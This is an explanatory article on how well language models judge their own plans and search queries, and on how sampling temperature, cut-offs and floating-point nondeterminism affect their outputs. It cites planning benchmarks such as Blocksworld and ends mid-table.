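# How reliably language models judge their own plans and search queries, and what sampling randomness does to those judgements

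## How agents generate plans and queries and then judge them

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a list of probabilities. An AI agent is a program that gives such a model a goal, carries out the actions the model writes, such as a web search or a booking, and feeds the results back. Because the draws are partly random, the same request can produce different plans on different runs, especially at a higher temperature, which is the setting that controls this randomness. Many agents use this variation by collecting several plans or search queries from the model, then asking the same model which is right, which is best, or how likely one is to succeed. A candidate is one plan, answer or query collected in this way, before the agent has chosen anything. A judge is a language model used to assess a candidate, and self-judgement is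 when a model assesses a candidate it wrote.

*PlanGenLLMs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of planning with language models, lists what a trip to San Francisco involves: searching for flights, buying tickets that fit the budget and schedule, arranging transport to the airport, and thinking of alternatives in case of a cancellation. Suppose the traveller has $400 and a meeting at two o'clock on Friday. The agent asks the model for three plans. The first uses a cheap flight that lands at 1.40, the second a morning flight that costs $520, and the third a Thursday evening flight with a night in a hostel. The agent then sends each plan back to the model and asks whether it meets the budget and the meeting time. If the model approves a plan, the agent books it. If the model rejects all three, the agent asks for new ones, usually including the rejected plans and the objections to them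 in the request, and gives up after a fixed number of rounds. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) sets that limit at 15.

Nothing outside the model checks the plan before the agent spends the money.

### What a plan is

Trip planning makes a poor test because people can disagree about whether a plan is good. Researchers therefore often study planning in small artificial worlds where a program can check whether a plan is correct. The usual format is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes a problem by its start state, its goal and the allowed actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which describe how it changes the world. A plan is correct if each action's preconditions hold when the agent takes it and the final state satisfies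 the goal.

The best-known of these worlds is Blocksworld, a table with some blocks and a hand that moves one block at a time. It has four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is on the table, nothing is on x, the hand is empty | The hand holds x |
| Put down x | The hand holds x | x is on the table, the hand is empty |
| Stack x on y | The hand holds x, nothing is on y | x is on y, the hand is empty |
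| Unstack x from y | x is on y, nothing is on x, the hand is empty | The hand holds x, nothing is on y |

In a planning problem with three blocks, C starts on top of A, while A and B start on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Six actions are enough: unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. A more tempting plan clears A in the same way, then stacks A on B, because that comes first in the goal, and tries to pick up B. This last step fails because A is on top of B. If the plan stops after stacking A on B, every action is legal, but B is still not on C.

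A program can find both faults by following the actions and tracking the state. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) describes one such program, the plan checker VAL, which uses the domain definition to validate a plan and point out its errors. A checker that approves only valid plans is a sound verifier, and experiments on self-judgement use one to grade the model's verdicts.

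### What a search query does

Other agents search for information before they answer. Older systems typically fetched documents once and wrote an answer from them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes search agents as issuing and refining queries over several steps and assessing the quality of the results. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) treats the process as a repeated choice between searching, which adds the top-ranked documents to the agent's history, and answering, which ends the run. *Agentic-R* (2026) describes a model that reasons about what information is still missing before each query and stops searching once it considers the information sufficient. An agent therefore judges its own progress each time it decides whether to search again, even if it never scores a query.

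The wording of a query matters because the model sees only a small part of the collection. In the search runs of *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), each query returned five results, each with a title and a 500-character preview. The agent could also open pages, which were truncated to 6,000 characters. It had up to 20 rounds before a final request forced it to answer. A query for "San Francisco flights Friday" may return five pages of general travel advice, and the agent's next steps then build on the wrong pages. *SmartSearch* (2026) also argues that poor intermediate queries can derail a whole run.

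Search queries have no equivalent of VAL, the automatic plan validator, because they have no preconditions to check. A query's value depends on the documents it retrieves and how the agent uses them, so a judge must either guess from the wording before the search or read the results afterwards.

### Four forms of self-judgement

The simplest form is a yes-or-no verdict. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) give the model the domain definition and ask it to do in writing roughly what VAL does by computation: take each action in turn, look up and check its preconditions, and write out the resulting state. The answer must end by declaring the plan correct or wrong, or stating that it misses the goal. In one printed run on a problem with five blocks, the model rejects a first plan because it picks up a block with another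 on top, a second for much the same reason, and a third because it picks up from the table a block that is not on the table. It then approves a plan of eight actions. All four verdicts are right, although the state written out in the last one lists the same block as both clear and not clear, and the approved plan's final two actions only lift a block and put it back where it was.

A judge can also return a numerical score. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) have the model rate a partial solution from 1 to 10, or label it sure, likely or impossible, and the program turns the label into a number. An agent can use scores to rank its candidates and to set an acceptance threshold, the score a candidate must reach before the agent acts on it. But a score of 7 has no fixed meaning, so nobody can tell from it how often trips with that score work out.

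The model can compare several candidates at once and pick the best. Yao and colleagues use this method when success is hard to score directly, as with the coherence of a piece of writing. The model has to pick one even when every candidate fails, such as three trips that would all make the traveller miss the meeting.

The remaining form is a probability of success. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark for search agents, instructs the model to give a percentage of confidence with its answer, and the agents in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) must add a confidence from 0 to 100. Unlike an ordinary score, a probability implies how often the answers should be correct, and it is wrong if the actual rate differs. For example, about four in five of the answers given 80% confidence should be correct.

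### How a judgement can be right or wrong

A yes-or-no verdict on a candidate has four possible outcomes:

| | The candidate is correct | The candidate is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The judge approves** | True positive: the agent books a trip that works | False positive: the agent books a trip that fails |
| **The judge rejects** | False negative: the agent throws away a good trip | True negative: the agent throws away a bad trip |

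The false positive rate is the share of wrong candidates that the judge approves, and the false negative rate is the share of correct candidates that it rejects. When GPT-4 judged its own final Blocksworld plans in a study by Valmeekam and colleagues, it approved 38 of the 45 wrong plans, a false positive rate of 84%. It also approved 54 correct plans, so 41% of the plans it approved were wrong. The 41% is the relevant figure for someone about to act on an approved plan, but the false positive rate is better for comparing judges, because the share of wrong plans among the approved ones also depends on how good the plans were to begin with.

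In a loop, a false positive ends the process and the agent acts on a bad plan, while a false negative makes the agent try again, which takes time and money and may produce a worse plan than the one it rejected.

A judge that gives scores or probabilities can be assessed on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual success rates. Discrimination is the ability to score correct candidates above wrong ones, whatever the absolute numbers. A judge can have either without the other. If 70% of an agent's trip plans work and the judge gives each one a 70% chance of working, it is perfectly calibrated but can't help choose between them. If it gives every good plan 95% and every bad plan 90%, it discriminates perfectly but greatly overestimates the bad plans' chances. Picking the best of several candidates requires only discrimination, but deciding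 whether that candidate is good enough to act on also requires calibration, or at least a threshold set from past results.

### Why checking might be easier than finding

The case for self-judgement rests largely on the old computer science idea that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. A standard example is graph colouring, which means giving each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two connected points share a colour. Finding a colouring can take a very long search, but checking one takes a single pass over the connections. Blocksworld is similar on a smaller scale, since the planner must choose a good sequence of actions from many, while the checker follows one sequence and tests at most three preconditions per action. If a model finds good plans only some of the time but can reliably recognise them, then sampling more candidates and keeping those that pass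 should improve the agent without further training.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, object that this reasoning may not apply to language models. Computational difficulty measures how many steps an algorithm needs, so it predicts what will be easy for a model only if the model runs the algorithm. They suspect that models do something closer to approximate retrieval, producing text that resembles their training data. If so, a model asked whether a plan is valid may answer with the sort of thing people write after a plan, however few steps a proper check would take. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* had already claimed that models are no better at verifying plans than at generating them.

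The objection is a good one. It shows that we can't infer from the problem alone how easy checking will be, but not that models can't check. Much depends on whether the model actually works through the steps, and the prompt has some influence on this. Bohnet and colleagues found that most of the benefit of self-judgement disappeared when they stopped telling the model to verify each action. The classical argument also hardly applies to much of ordinary agent work, because a short calculation can't establish whether a hostel is pleasant enough or a query is well worded.

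### The designs of 2023 and the doubts that followed

Three designs from 2023 relied on models to judge their own work. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write a draft, comment on it and use the comments to revise it, for up to four rounds. They tested this on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. The gains were very uneven. Preference for GPT-4's dialogue responses rose from 25% to 75%, but its score on mathematics problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Mathematics improved little because the models were poor at judging their solutions. ChatGPT's comment on 94% of them was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain in mathematics rose to more than five points.

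Reflexion adds a memory. The agent attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and after a failure the model writes a short note on what went wrong, which it reads before trying again. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Reflexion* that the method relies on the model's ability to evaluate itself, or on hand-written rules instead, and they expected it to improve as models did. Not all of their results test self-judgement. On HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared the agent's answer with the known one. Their programming experiments come closer, since the model wrote its own unit tests (small checks that a program gives the expected output) and a computer ran them. With GPT-4, success rose from 80% to 91% on the HumanEval benchmark but fell from 80% to 77% on another, MBPP. The quality of the tests explains much of the difference,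 since 1.4% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong on HumanEval, compared with 16.3% on MBPP.

Tree of Thoughts has the model propose several next steps at each stage, judge how promising each one is, and continue only from the best. On the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers into 24 by arithmetic, GPT-4 solved 4% of 100 hard games when it wrote out its reasoning in one go and 74% with Tree of Thoughts. When it made 100 attempts per game without Tree of Thoughts, at least one was right in 49% of the games. Early judging helps here because about 60% of those attempts could no longer succeed after the first step. Yao and colleagues needed the judgements only to be "approximately helpful" in deciding where to look next.

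All three methods still appear in recent work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents Tree of Thoughts, *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Self-Refine as one way of using more computation to answer a question, and *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) includes an agent built on Reflexion.

Early in 2024, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the planning of LLM agents*, surveyed the field and wrote the idea of generating several plans and selecting one as a pair of formulas:

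P = plan(E, g; Θ, 𝒫)
p* = select(E, g, P; Θ, F)

Here E is the environment, g the goal, 𝒫 the prompt, P the set of candidate plans, F the search strategy and p* the selected plan. Θ, the language model's parameters, appears in both lines because the model that writes the plans also helps select one. Besides the extra computation required, the survey raised two doubts about the second line. How well language models rank things was "still under scrutiny", and their randomness might make the selection inconsistent. The survey's experiments, which used the older OpenAI model text-davinci-003, compared whole methods by success and expense and did not isolate either problem.

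The two doubts need different remedies. If a model picks a different trip each time it sees the same three, the agent may get a more stable choice by asking repeatedly and taking the most common answer. Asking repeatedly won't change a model's consistent preference for the flight landing at 1.40.

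## How sampling settings change the plans a model proposes

An agent that requests three plans gains nothing if the model writes the same plan each time. How much the plans differ depends mainly on the temperature and the sampling cut-off, a rule that removes unlikely tokens before the software draws one. The agent's developer chooses both settings. The plans also vary with how busy the computer running the model is, and this variation can remain even at a temperature of zero.

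### Temperature

Before each token, the model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The software then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary so that the probabilities add up to 1.

In the Blocksworld problem from the previous section, once the hand has put down C, all three blocks are on the table and the model can pick up A, B or C next. The right choice is B. Suppose each action is a single token and the model gives B a score of 2, A a score of 1 and C a score of 0. At T = 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their total of 11.11 gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 1.5, the scores are first divided by 1.5 to give 1.33, 0.67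 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15. The model now picks up C about once in seven attempts instead of once in eleven.

Temperature widens or narrows the gaps between the scores but never changes their order. As the temperature T falls towards zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 1. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

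### Top-k, top-p and min-p

There are three common cut-offs. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most likely token's probability. The software then rescales the surviving probabilities to add up to 1. Top-p began as a way to improve ordinary prose. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the finding that greedy decoding often produces repetitive text.

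With a top-p of 0.9, the model in the Blocksworld example can propose picking up C at T = 1.5 but not at T = 1. At T = 1, picking up B and picking up A have a combined probability of 0.91, which is enough to reach the cut-off, so the software removes the option of picking up C. At T = 1.5, the same two actions reach only 0.85, so C stays in with its full 15%. The probability of picking up C jumps from zero to 10% when the temperature reaches about 1.07.

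The effect of min-p also depends on the temperature. A min-p of 0.2 removes C at T = 1, where C is 0.14 times as likely as B, but keeps it at T = 1.5, where C is 0.26 times as likely. Only top-k is unaffected by temperature. With k = 2, it removes C at every temperature because C always ranks third.

So a temperature means little unless the cut-off is stated with it. For example, in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) drew their random samples at a temperature of 0.7 with a top-p of 0.95, and those settings would also eliminate C. These figures assume that the software applies the temperature before top-p. If it applied top-p first, to the unadjusted probabilities, C would be eliminated at both temperatures.

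### How one token leads to a different plan

Each token the software draws becomes part of the model's input for the next one. If the sampled step is to pick up B, the natural continuation is to stack B on C and finish the tower. If the step is to pick up A, the natural continuation is a faulty plan that stacks A on B too early. The plan can fail even if every later step is sensible given the text so far.

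In an agent, one different token can lead to a different tool call or search query, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken*. A trip planner that happens to write "Thursday" early on will search for hostels, while one that writes "Friday" will search for morning flights. After one round, the two runs have different information to work from.

A higher temperature can help or hurt, depending on where the model's ranking is wrong. Suppose a plan needs six actions, the same three scores apply at each step, and a single wrong action ruins the plan. The table gives the chance that one attempt succeeds.

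| Temperature | The top-scoring action is right at all six steps | The second-ranked action is right at one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| 1.5 | 3.2% | 1.6% |

Randomness can only lower the success rate if the model ranks every step correctly, but if it ranks one step wrongly, greedy decoding fails every time and a moderate temperature works better than either zero or a high one. Real planning leaves more room for error, because many problems have several valid plans and an agent can often undo a bad move, but the same trade-off applies. A low temperature is usually better for an agent that takes a single plan. An agent that collects many plans can accept a lower success rate on each one in exchange for some chance of solving problems where the model's first choice is wrong.

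### How much extra candidates help

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of k candidates is correct. Yuan and colleagues use the common name Pass@K for the same idea. If one candidate is correct with probability p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p. If the candidates are independent, all k are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on one attempt in five would produce at least one correct plan among ten candidates 89% of the time. In the table's harder case, 20 candidates at a temperature of 0.5 would include a correct plan 69% of the time, while 20 greedy candidates would all be the same wrong plan.

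When p is an average over many problems, real coverage is usually lower than the formula gives. Suppose the model succeeds 40% of the time on half the problems and never on the other half. The average is still 20%, but ten candidates cover almost all of the easier half and none of the harder half, so coverage is about 50% rather than 89%. Extra candidates don't increase coverage on problems the model has already solved or on problems where p is zero.

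In Yao and colleagues' Game of 24 tests, GPT-4 succeeded on 4% of attempts, and 100 attempts produced at least one right answer in 49% of games. If the 4% success rate had applied equally to every game, that figure would have been 98%.

The usual explanation for this is that samples repeat the same mistakes. That is true, but separate draws from the same prompt are still statistically independent, and the formula holds for a single problem with that problem's own p. The repetition affects the value of p. A model that nearly always stacks A on B first has a p close to zero on every problem where that move is a mistake, and its candidates will look nearly identical.

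Candidate plans can also be statistically dependent. If an agent looks up flights once and then asks for three plans, all three rely on the same search. If that search returns an out-of-date timetable 30% of the time, coverage can't exceed 70%, however many plans the model writes. Plans requested in a single response are also dependent, because the model writes the later ones with the earlier ones in its context.

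Coverage measures only whether the samples include a correct plan. A sound verifier can pick that plan out, but an agent without one has to rely on the model's judgement.

### What temperature did in planning tests

Deng, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *PlanU*, tested how temperature affects planning. PlanU combines a language model with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries many sequences of actions and focuses more on those that have worked well so far. The researchers varied the temperature for PlanU and for RAP, an earlier tree-search method. Success rates stayed "largely stable", and PlanU's was higher at every temperature tested. They do not quantify the variation in their discussion.

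The result is probably due largely to the search. PlanU opens a branch for every available action and uses the model's probabilities only to set each branch's starting value, which it then corrects with rewards from the environment. RAP asks the model several times what an action would lead to and keeps the most common answer. Both methods therefore reduce the effect of any single sample. A model that writes a whole plan in one pass has no such protection, so the PlanU result is weak evidence that temperature is harmless for such plans.

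The search method mattered more than the temperature in the same study. Deng and colleagues made Blocksworld harder by having each action fail 20% of the time. On problems that need six actions, GPT-4.1 succeeded 65% of the time with PlanU, 34% with RAP and 22% when it only reasoned step by step. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rates were nearly the same. Both models are well behind those of December 2026, but a developer with limited time would still do better to work on the search method before the temperature.

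Joshi and colleagues stress the opposite danger, too little randomness. They report that accuracy drops sharply when methods that rely on several lines of reasoning, such as majority voting and Tree of Thoughts, have to use greedy decoding. This drop is expected from the coverage argument, since a vote among identical answers is no better than one answer.

Bohnet and colleagues also tested temperature in their self-critique study. The PlanU test varied temperature but not top-p or min-p, and results that are stable under one cut-off may not be stable under another. In the Blocksworld example, with top-p at 0.9, the model never picks up C when the temperature rises from 0.7 to 1 but can when it rises to 1.1, so a test that stopped at 1 would miss the change.

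### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same plan

The same request often produces different plans even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which describes sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a version of Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

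The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total because of rounding. Computers store most numbers in a model with a fixed number of significant digits, a format called floating point, and round after every addition. A computer that keeps three digits would round 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice would still give 1,000. If it added the two 4s first and then the 1,000, it would get 1,008, which it would round to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, although the true total is zero.

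Language models usually run in BF16, a number format that keeps only about two or three decimal digits. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The result depends on the order in BF16, but the two orders they tried gave the same result in FP32, which has twice as many bits.

The order of addition can change between two identical requests because the server, to save money, processes many users' requests together in a batch, which changes constantly as requests arrive and finish. The graphics processor divides up its sums to suit the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the request is alone, two parts of the processor share the work and the result is (a + b) + (c + d). If three other requests are present, there is enough work for every part, so one part adds all four numbers from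 left to right. The last digits of the result may therefore differ even though the request is the same.

Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor and got exactly the same result each time. The company was correcting a popular explanation, which it quotes from Yuan and colleagues, that outputs vary because the processor's parallel parts finish in an unpredictable order. The server is predictable if one knows every request it is handling, but its output looks random to a single user, who doesn't know the other requests. The correction doesn't affect the measurements of Yuan and colleagues, who varied the batch size and the hardware deliberately.

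Tiny differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which a model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one run. On another run "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured these shifts in *Beyond Reproducibility*, running four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of processor, with 50 runs per setting. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved.

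The temperature formula explains this pattern. With two candidate tokens at T = 1, a small change d in the gap between their scores shifts a token's probability p by roughly p(1 − p)d. That is 0.25d when the tokens are tied and about 0.01d when one of them has a probability of 99%. Fu and colleagues also point out that rounding noise can reverse the ranking of the tokens, which temperature does not change.

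Once two outputs differ by a single token, the text that follows soon differs too. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then again on a server handling several at once. The two versions usually agreed for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, most pairs had almost no more matching text.

### How much the output changes

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature zero under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. In 16-bit precision (BF16), the output of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to reason at length, differed between combinations on more than 90% of the problems in MATH500, a set of mathematics questions. In 32-bit precision (FP32), it differed on 2.2%.

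The scores varied much less than the text. On MATH500, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the 12 combinations was about one percentage point in BF16. It was about nine points on AIME 2024, a harder mathematics test, but that test has only 30 questions, so one answer shifts the score by more than three points. Response length on AIME varied by about 9,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B had a standard deviation of under two points on AIME, but it writes much shorter answers, which have fewer places where a near-tie between tokens can be resolved differently.

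None of these experiments involved planning, so we can only infer how often the noise turns a valid plan into an invalid one. Plans are likely to diverge, because models tend to reason at length before writing one and often face several reasonable next steps. But two plans can differ in every sentence and still include the same flight. On MATH500, the text changed far more than the scores did, which suggests that counting different outputs exaggerates the practical effect.

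The measurements also come from open-weight models, most of them small by the standards of December 2026. Fu and colleagues found similar amounts of noise in versions of Google's Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, so increasing size alone may not remove it. A more confident model should be less affected, because fewer of its choices are close. There is also no safe batch size to recommend, because Fu and colleagues saw more variation with larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues saw more with smaller ones.

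An agent's plan can vary between runs even at temperature zero, so a single run is one sample rather than the model's definitive plan. The same variation can affect how the model judges a plan.

### The cost of repeatable output

Engineers can remove the batch effect with batch-invariant inference, which forces the processor to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab switched it on, all 1,000 responses about Feynman were identical. This method is slower, because the processor can no longer divide its work in whichever way is fastest.

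| Test | Ordinary server | Batch-invariant server |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab: 1,000 short responses from Qwen3-8B | 26 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Gond and colleagues: 11 requests running together | 931 tokens per second | 415 tokens per second |
| Zhao and colleagues: one generation step for 32 requests | 19.4 milliseconds | 88.4 milliseconds |

In the test by Gond and colleagues, only one of the 11 requests needed repeatable output, but all 11 slowed down because they shared a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, an open-source program for running models, but still recommends repeatable output mainly for debugging. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, part of the manual for a similar program, describes repeatable output as an option operators can turn on with certain processors.

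More recent designs try to reduce the slowdown. Gond and colleagues generate text at full speed, then recheck short stretches of it in a fixed order and regenerate from the point where the results differ. More than half of the requests needed no regeneration. Zhao and colleagues (August 2026) pad every batch to the same size with dummy entries and process each new prompt on its own, which brought their generation step down to 32.6 milliseconds. This is still slower than an ordinary server, but the slowdown is small enough that repeatable planning could become routine for developers who run their own models. Developers who rent a model from a hosted service generally can't control how it forms batches.

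Joshi and colleagues argue against making outputs repeatable at all, because a language model represents a range of possible outputs and insisting on one hides both what the model can do and how it can fail. This is a convincing argument against judging a planner by a single greedy run, but a weaker one against repeatable servers, because repeatability doesn't require temperature zero. SGLang lets each request include a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. An agent can request three plans at temperature 1 with different seeds, get three different plans, and get the same three again later by reusing the seeds. This helps a developer find out whether a failed trip came from bad candidate plans or a bad choice among them.

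Even then, only the model's part of the run repeats. Flights sell out and web pages change, and as Hydari and Iqbal note, setting a seed can't prevent that. To replay a whole run, the developer also has to save what each search and tool returned.

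## Asking the model whether its own plan is valid

In tests from 2023 and 2024, GPT-4 judged poorly whether its own plans were valid. Later models given more detailed instructions did much better. Some of the difference is real progress, but some comes from how researchers chose the plans and counted the errors.

### GPT-4 as its own judge

Valmeekam and colleagues ran their 15-round loop on 100 random Blocksworld problems, first with GPT-4 as both planner and judge, then with VAL as the judge.

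| Method | Problems solved (of 100) | Average number of plans per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 judges its own plans | 55 | 3.48 |
| VAL judges the plans | 88 | 4.18 |

The loop solved 15 more problems than a single attempt when GPT-4 judged its own plans, and 48 more than a single attempt when VAL judged them. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that some of the 15 may come from having more attempts. The loop's weak point was that GPT-4 judged too leniently. It rejected only seven of the 45 wrong final plans, along with one of the correct ones.

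In 2024, Stechly and colleagues, from the same research group, widened the test to four kinds of problem: Blocksworld, graph colouring, the Game of 24 and Mystery Blocksworld. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules of Blocksworld but replaces the names with unrelated words, so putting down a block becomes "succumb". They measured GPT-4's error rates as a judge on at least 500 proposed solutions to each kind of problem, then ran several versions of the loop on 100 problems of each kind.

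| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 10.4% | 6.5% | 18.6% | 0.5% |
| False negative rate | 20.7% | 95.8% | 15.5% | 97.1% |
| Solved in one attempt | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Solved with self-judgement | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Solved when a sound verifier names the first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Solved in 15 fresh attempts with a sound verifier | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |

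Self-judgement lowered accuracy on everything except Blocksworld. In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected almost every solution, right or wrong. Its low false positive rates there aren't evidence of good judgement, since rejecting every solution gives a false positive rate of zero. When GPT-4 coloured a graph correctly, it usually rejected the answer and ended up with a worse one. It typically objected that two points of the same colour were connected when they were not.

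For the last row of the table, Stechly and colleagues removed the feedback and sent GPT-4 the same request repeatedly, with no record of earlier failures, until a sound verifier accepted an answer. This kept most of the gain. With 25 attempts instead of 15, it did better than any form of feedback on every kind of problem except Blocksworld, where it reached 72%. On the Game of 24, 150 such attempts solved 70%, close to the 74% that Tree of Thoughts reached at about the same cost. Without a verifier, the extra attempts barely helped. Taking the most common of 15 answers gave 42% on Blocksworld, only slightly better than a single attempt.

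Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the critic's feedback matters much less than whether its verdict is right. Their results support this except in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 solved 60% of problems when the verifier's feedback was only that a plan was wrong, and 87% when it also identified the first mistake.

GPT-4 could not reliably supply that criticism itself. Given 100 Blocksworld plans that contained an impossible action, it rejected 70 but correctly explained the fault in only 8. Of 40 such plans that it had written itself, it rejected 25 and explained the fault correctly in none. An agent that feeds these explanations back to the planner will often ask it to repair faults that don't exist.

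### Why the same judge scored 84% and 19%

GPT-4's false positive rate on Blocksworld was 84% in the 2023 study and 18.6% in the 2024 study. The model hardly explains the gap, because both studies used GPT-4, but they used different sets of plans.

Of the 345 wrong plans in the 2024 test, Stechly and colleagues constructed 300. A hundred were random sequences of actions, and GPT-4 rejected all of them. Another hundred consisted of legal actions that missed the goal, and it rejected 98. Only 45 of the wrong plans came from GPT-4 itself, and it approved 17 of those, or 38%. (The published counts don't quite agree. The main results give 64 false positives, but the breakdown by type of plan adds up to 49, which would make the overall rate 14%.)

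That still leaves a large gap between 38% and 84%. Valmeekam and colleagues judged only the last plan from each run, and the loop stops at the first approval. When GPT-4 correctly rejects a bad plan, the loop replaces the plan and that verdict isn't counted, but a wrong approval is counted because that plan becomes final. Suppose the model never solves a certain problem and the judge approves 18.6% of wrong plans. The chance that it approves at least one of 15 such plans is 1 − (1 − 0.186)^15, or about 95%. Counting only final plans would therefore make the judge appear to approve nearly all wrong plans, even though it rejects about four out of five.

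The 2023 figures fit this explanation. An average of 3.48 plans per problem means about 348 plans in total. GPT-4 approved 92 of them, so it must have rejected about 256. If all the rejected plans were wrong, GPT-4 approved 38 of 294 wrong plans, or 13%. If half of them were right, the rate would still be only 23%. The 84% therefore correctly describes the loop's final results but greatly overstates how often GPT-4 misses a faulty plan.

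The 2024 test's sample of GPT-4's own plans had 55 correct and 45 wrong plans, the same split as the final plans of the 2023 loop. If these were the same plans, judging them again with a different prompt identified 28 of the 45 wrong ones, compared with 7 the first time.

### How much an approval is worth

Three rates determine how likely an approved plan is to be correct. Let p be the share of the model's plans that are correct, t the share of correct plans that the judge approves, and f the false positive rate. Out of all plans, a share pt are correct and approved, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and approved. The share of approved plans that are correct is therefore

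pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

GPT-4 solved 40% of Blocksworld problems in one attempt. At the 2024 rates, it would approve 84.5% of its correct plans and 18.6% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 plans, it would therefore approve about 34 correct plans and 11 wrong ones, so 75% of the approved plans would be correct, compared with 40% of all plans.

In the 2023 loop, only 54 of the 92 approved plans (59%) were correct. The choice of plans explains part of the shortfall. Of GPT-4's own plans, the judge approved 53 of the 55 correct ones and 17 of the 45 wrong ones. With those rates, the formula gives 63%.

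The loop also lowers the figure, because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose that out of 100 problems, the model solves 50 of them 80% of the time and the other 50 never. The average success rate is still 40%, and the formula still holds for the first round. But most of the easy problems then leave the loop with a correct plan, while most of the impossible ones stay in, which gives the judge another chance to accept a wrong plan. The table applies the 2024 rates to this example and treats each round as independent.

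| Round | Plans approved | Of these, correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 34 | 75% |
| 2 | 18 | 10 | 54% |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 31% |
| All 15 rounds | 98 | 47 | 48% |

By the end, the judge has approved a plan for almost every problem, but fewer than half of those plans work. Real rounds aren't independent, since the model reads its earlier attempts and may learn from them. Even so, an approval in the first round is much better evidence that a plan works than an approval in the tenth. If a trip planner rejects nine of its own itineraries and approves the tenth, that itinerary may well have a fault the planner can't detect. An agent with a fallible judge should probably stop after a few rounds and report that it failed.

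### Checking one action at a time

In December 2025, Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported far better results with an October 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. They wrote the problems in PDDL, put 16 solved examples in the planning prompt and allowed up to ten rounds of criticism. In some runs, the model judged each plan five times and they used the majority verdict.

| Test | One attempt | Self-judgement | Five votes | Perfect checker |
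|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.8% | 37.3% |
| Logistics (delivering packages) | 60.7% | 93.2% | – | 95.0% |
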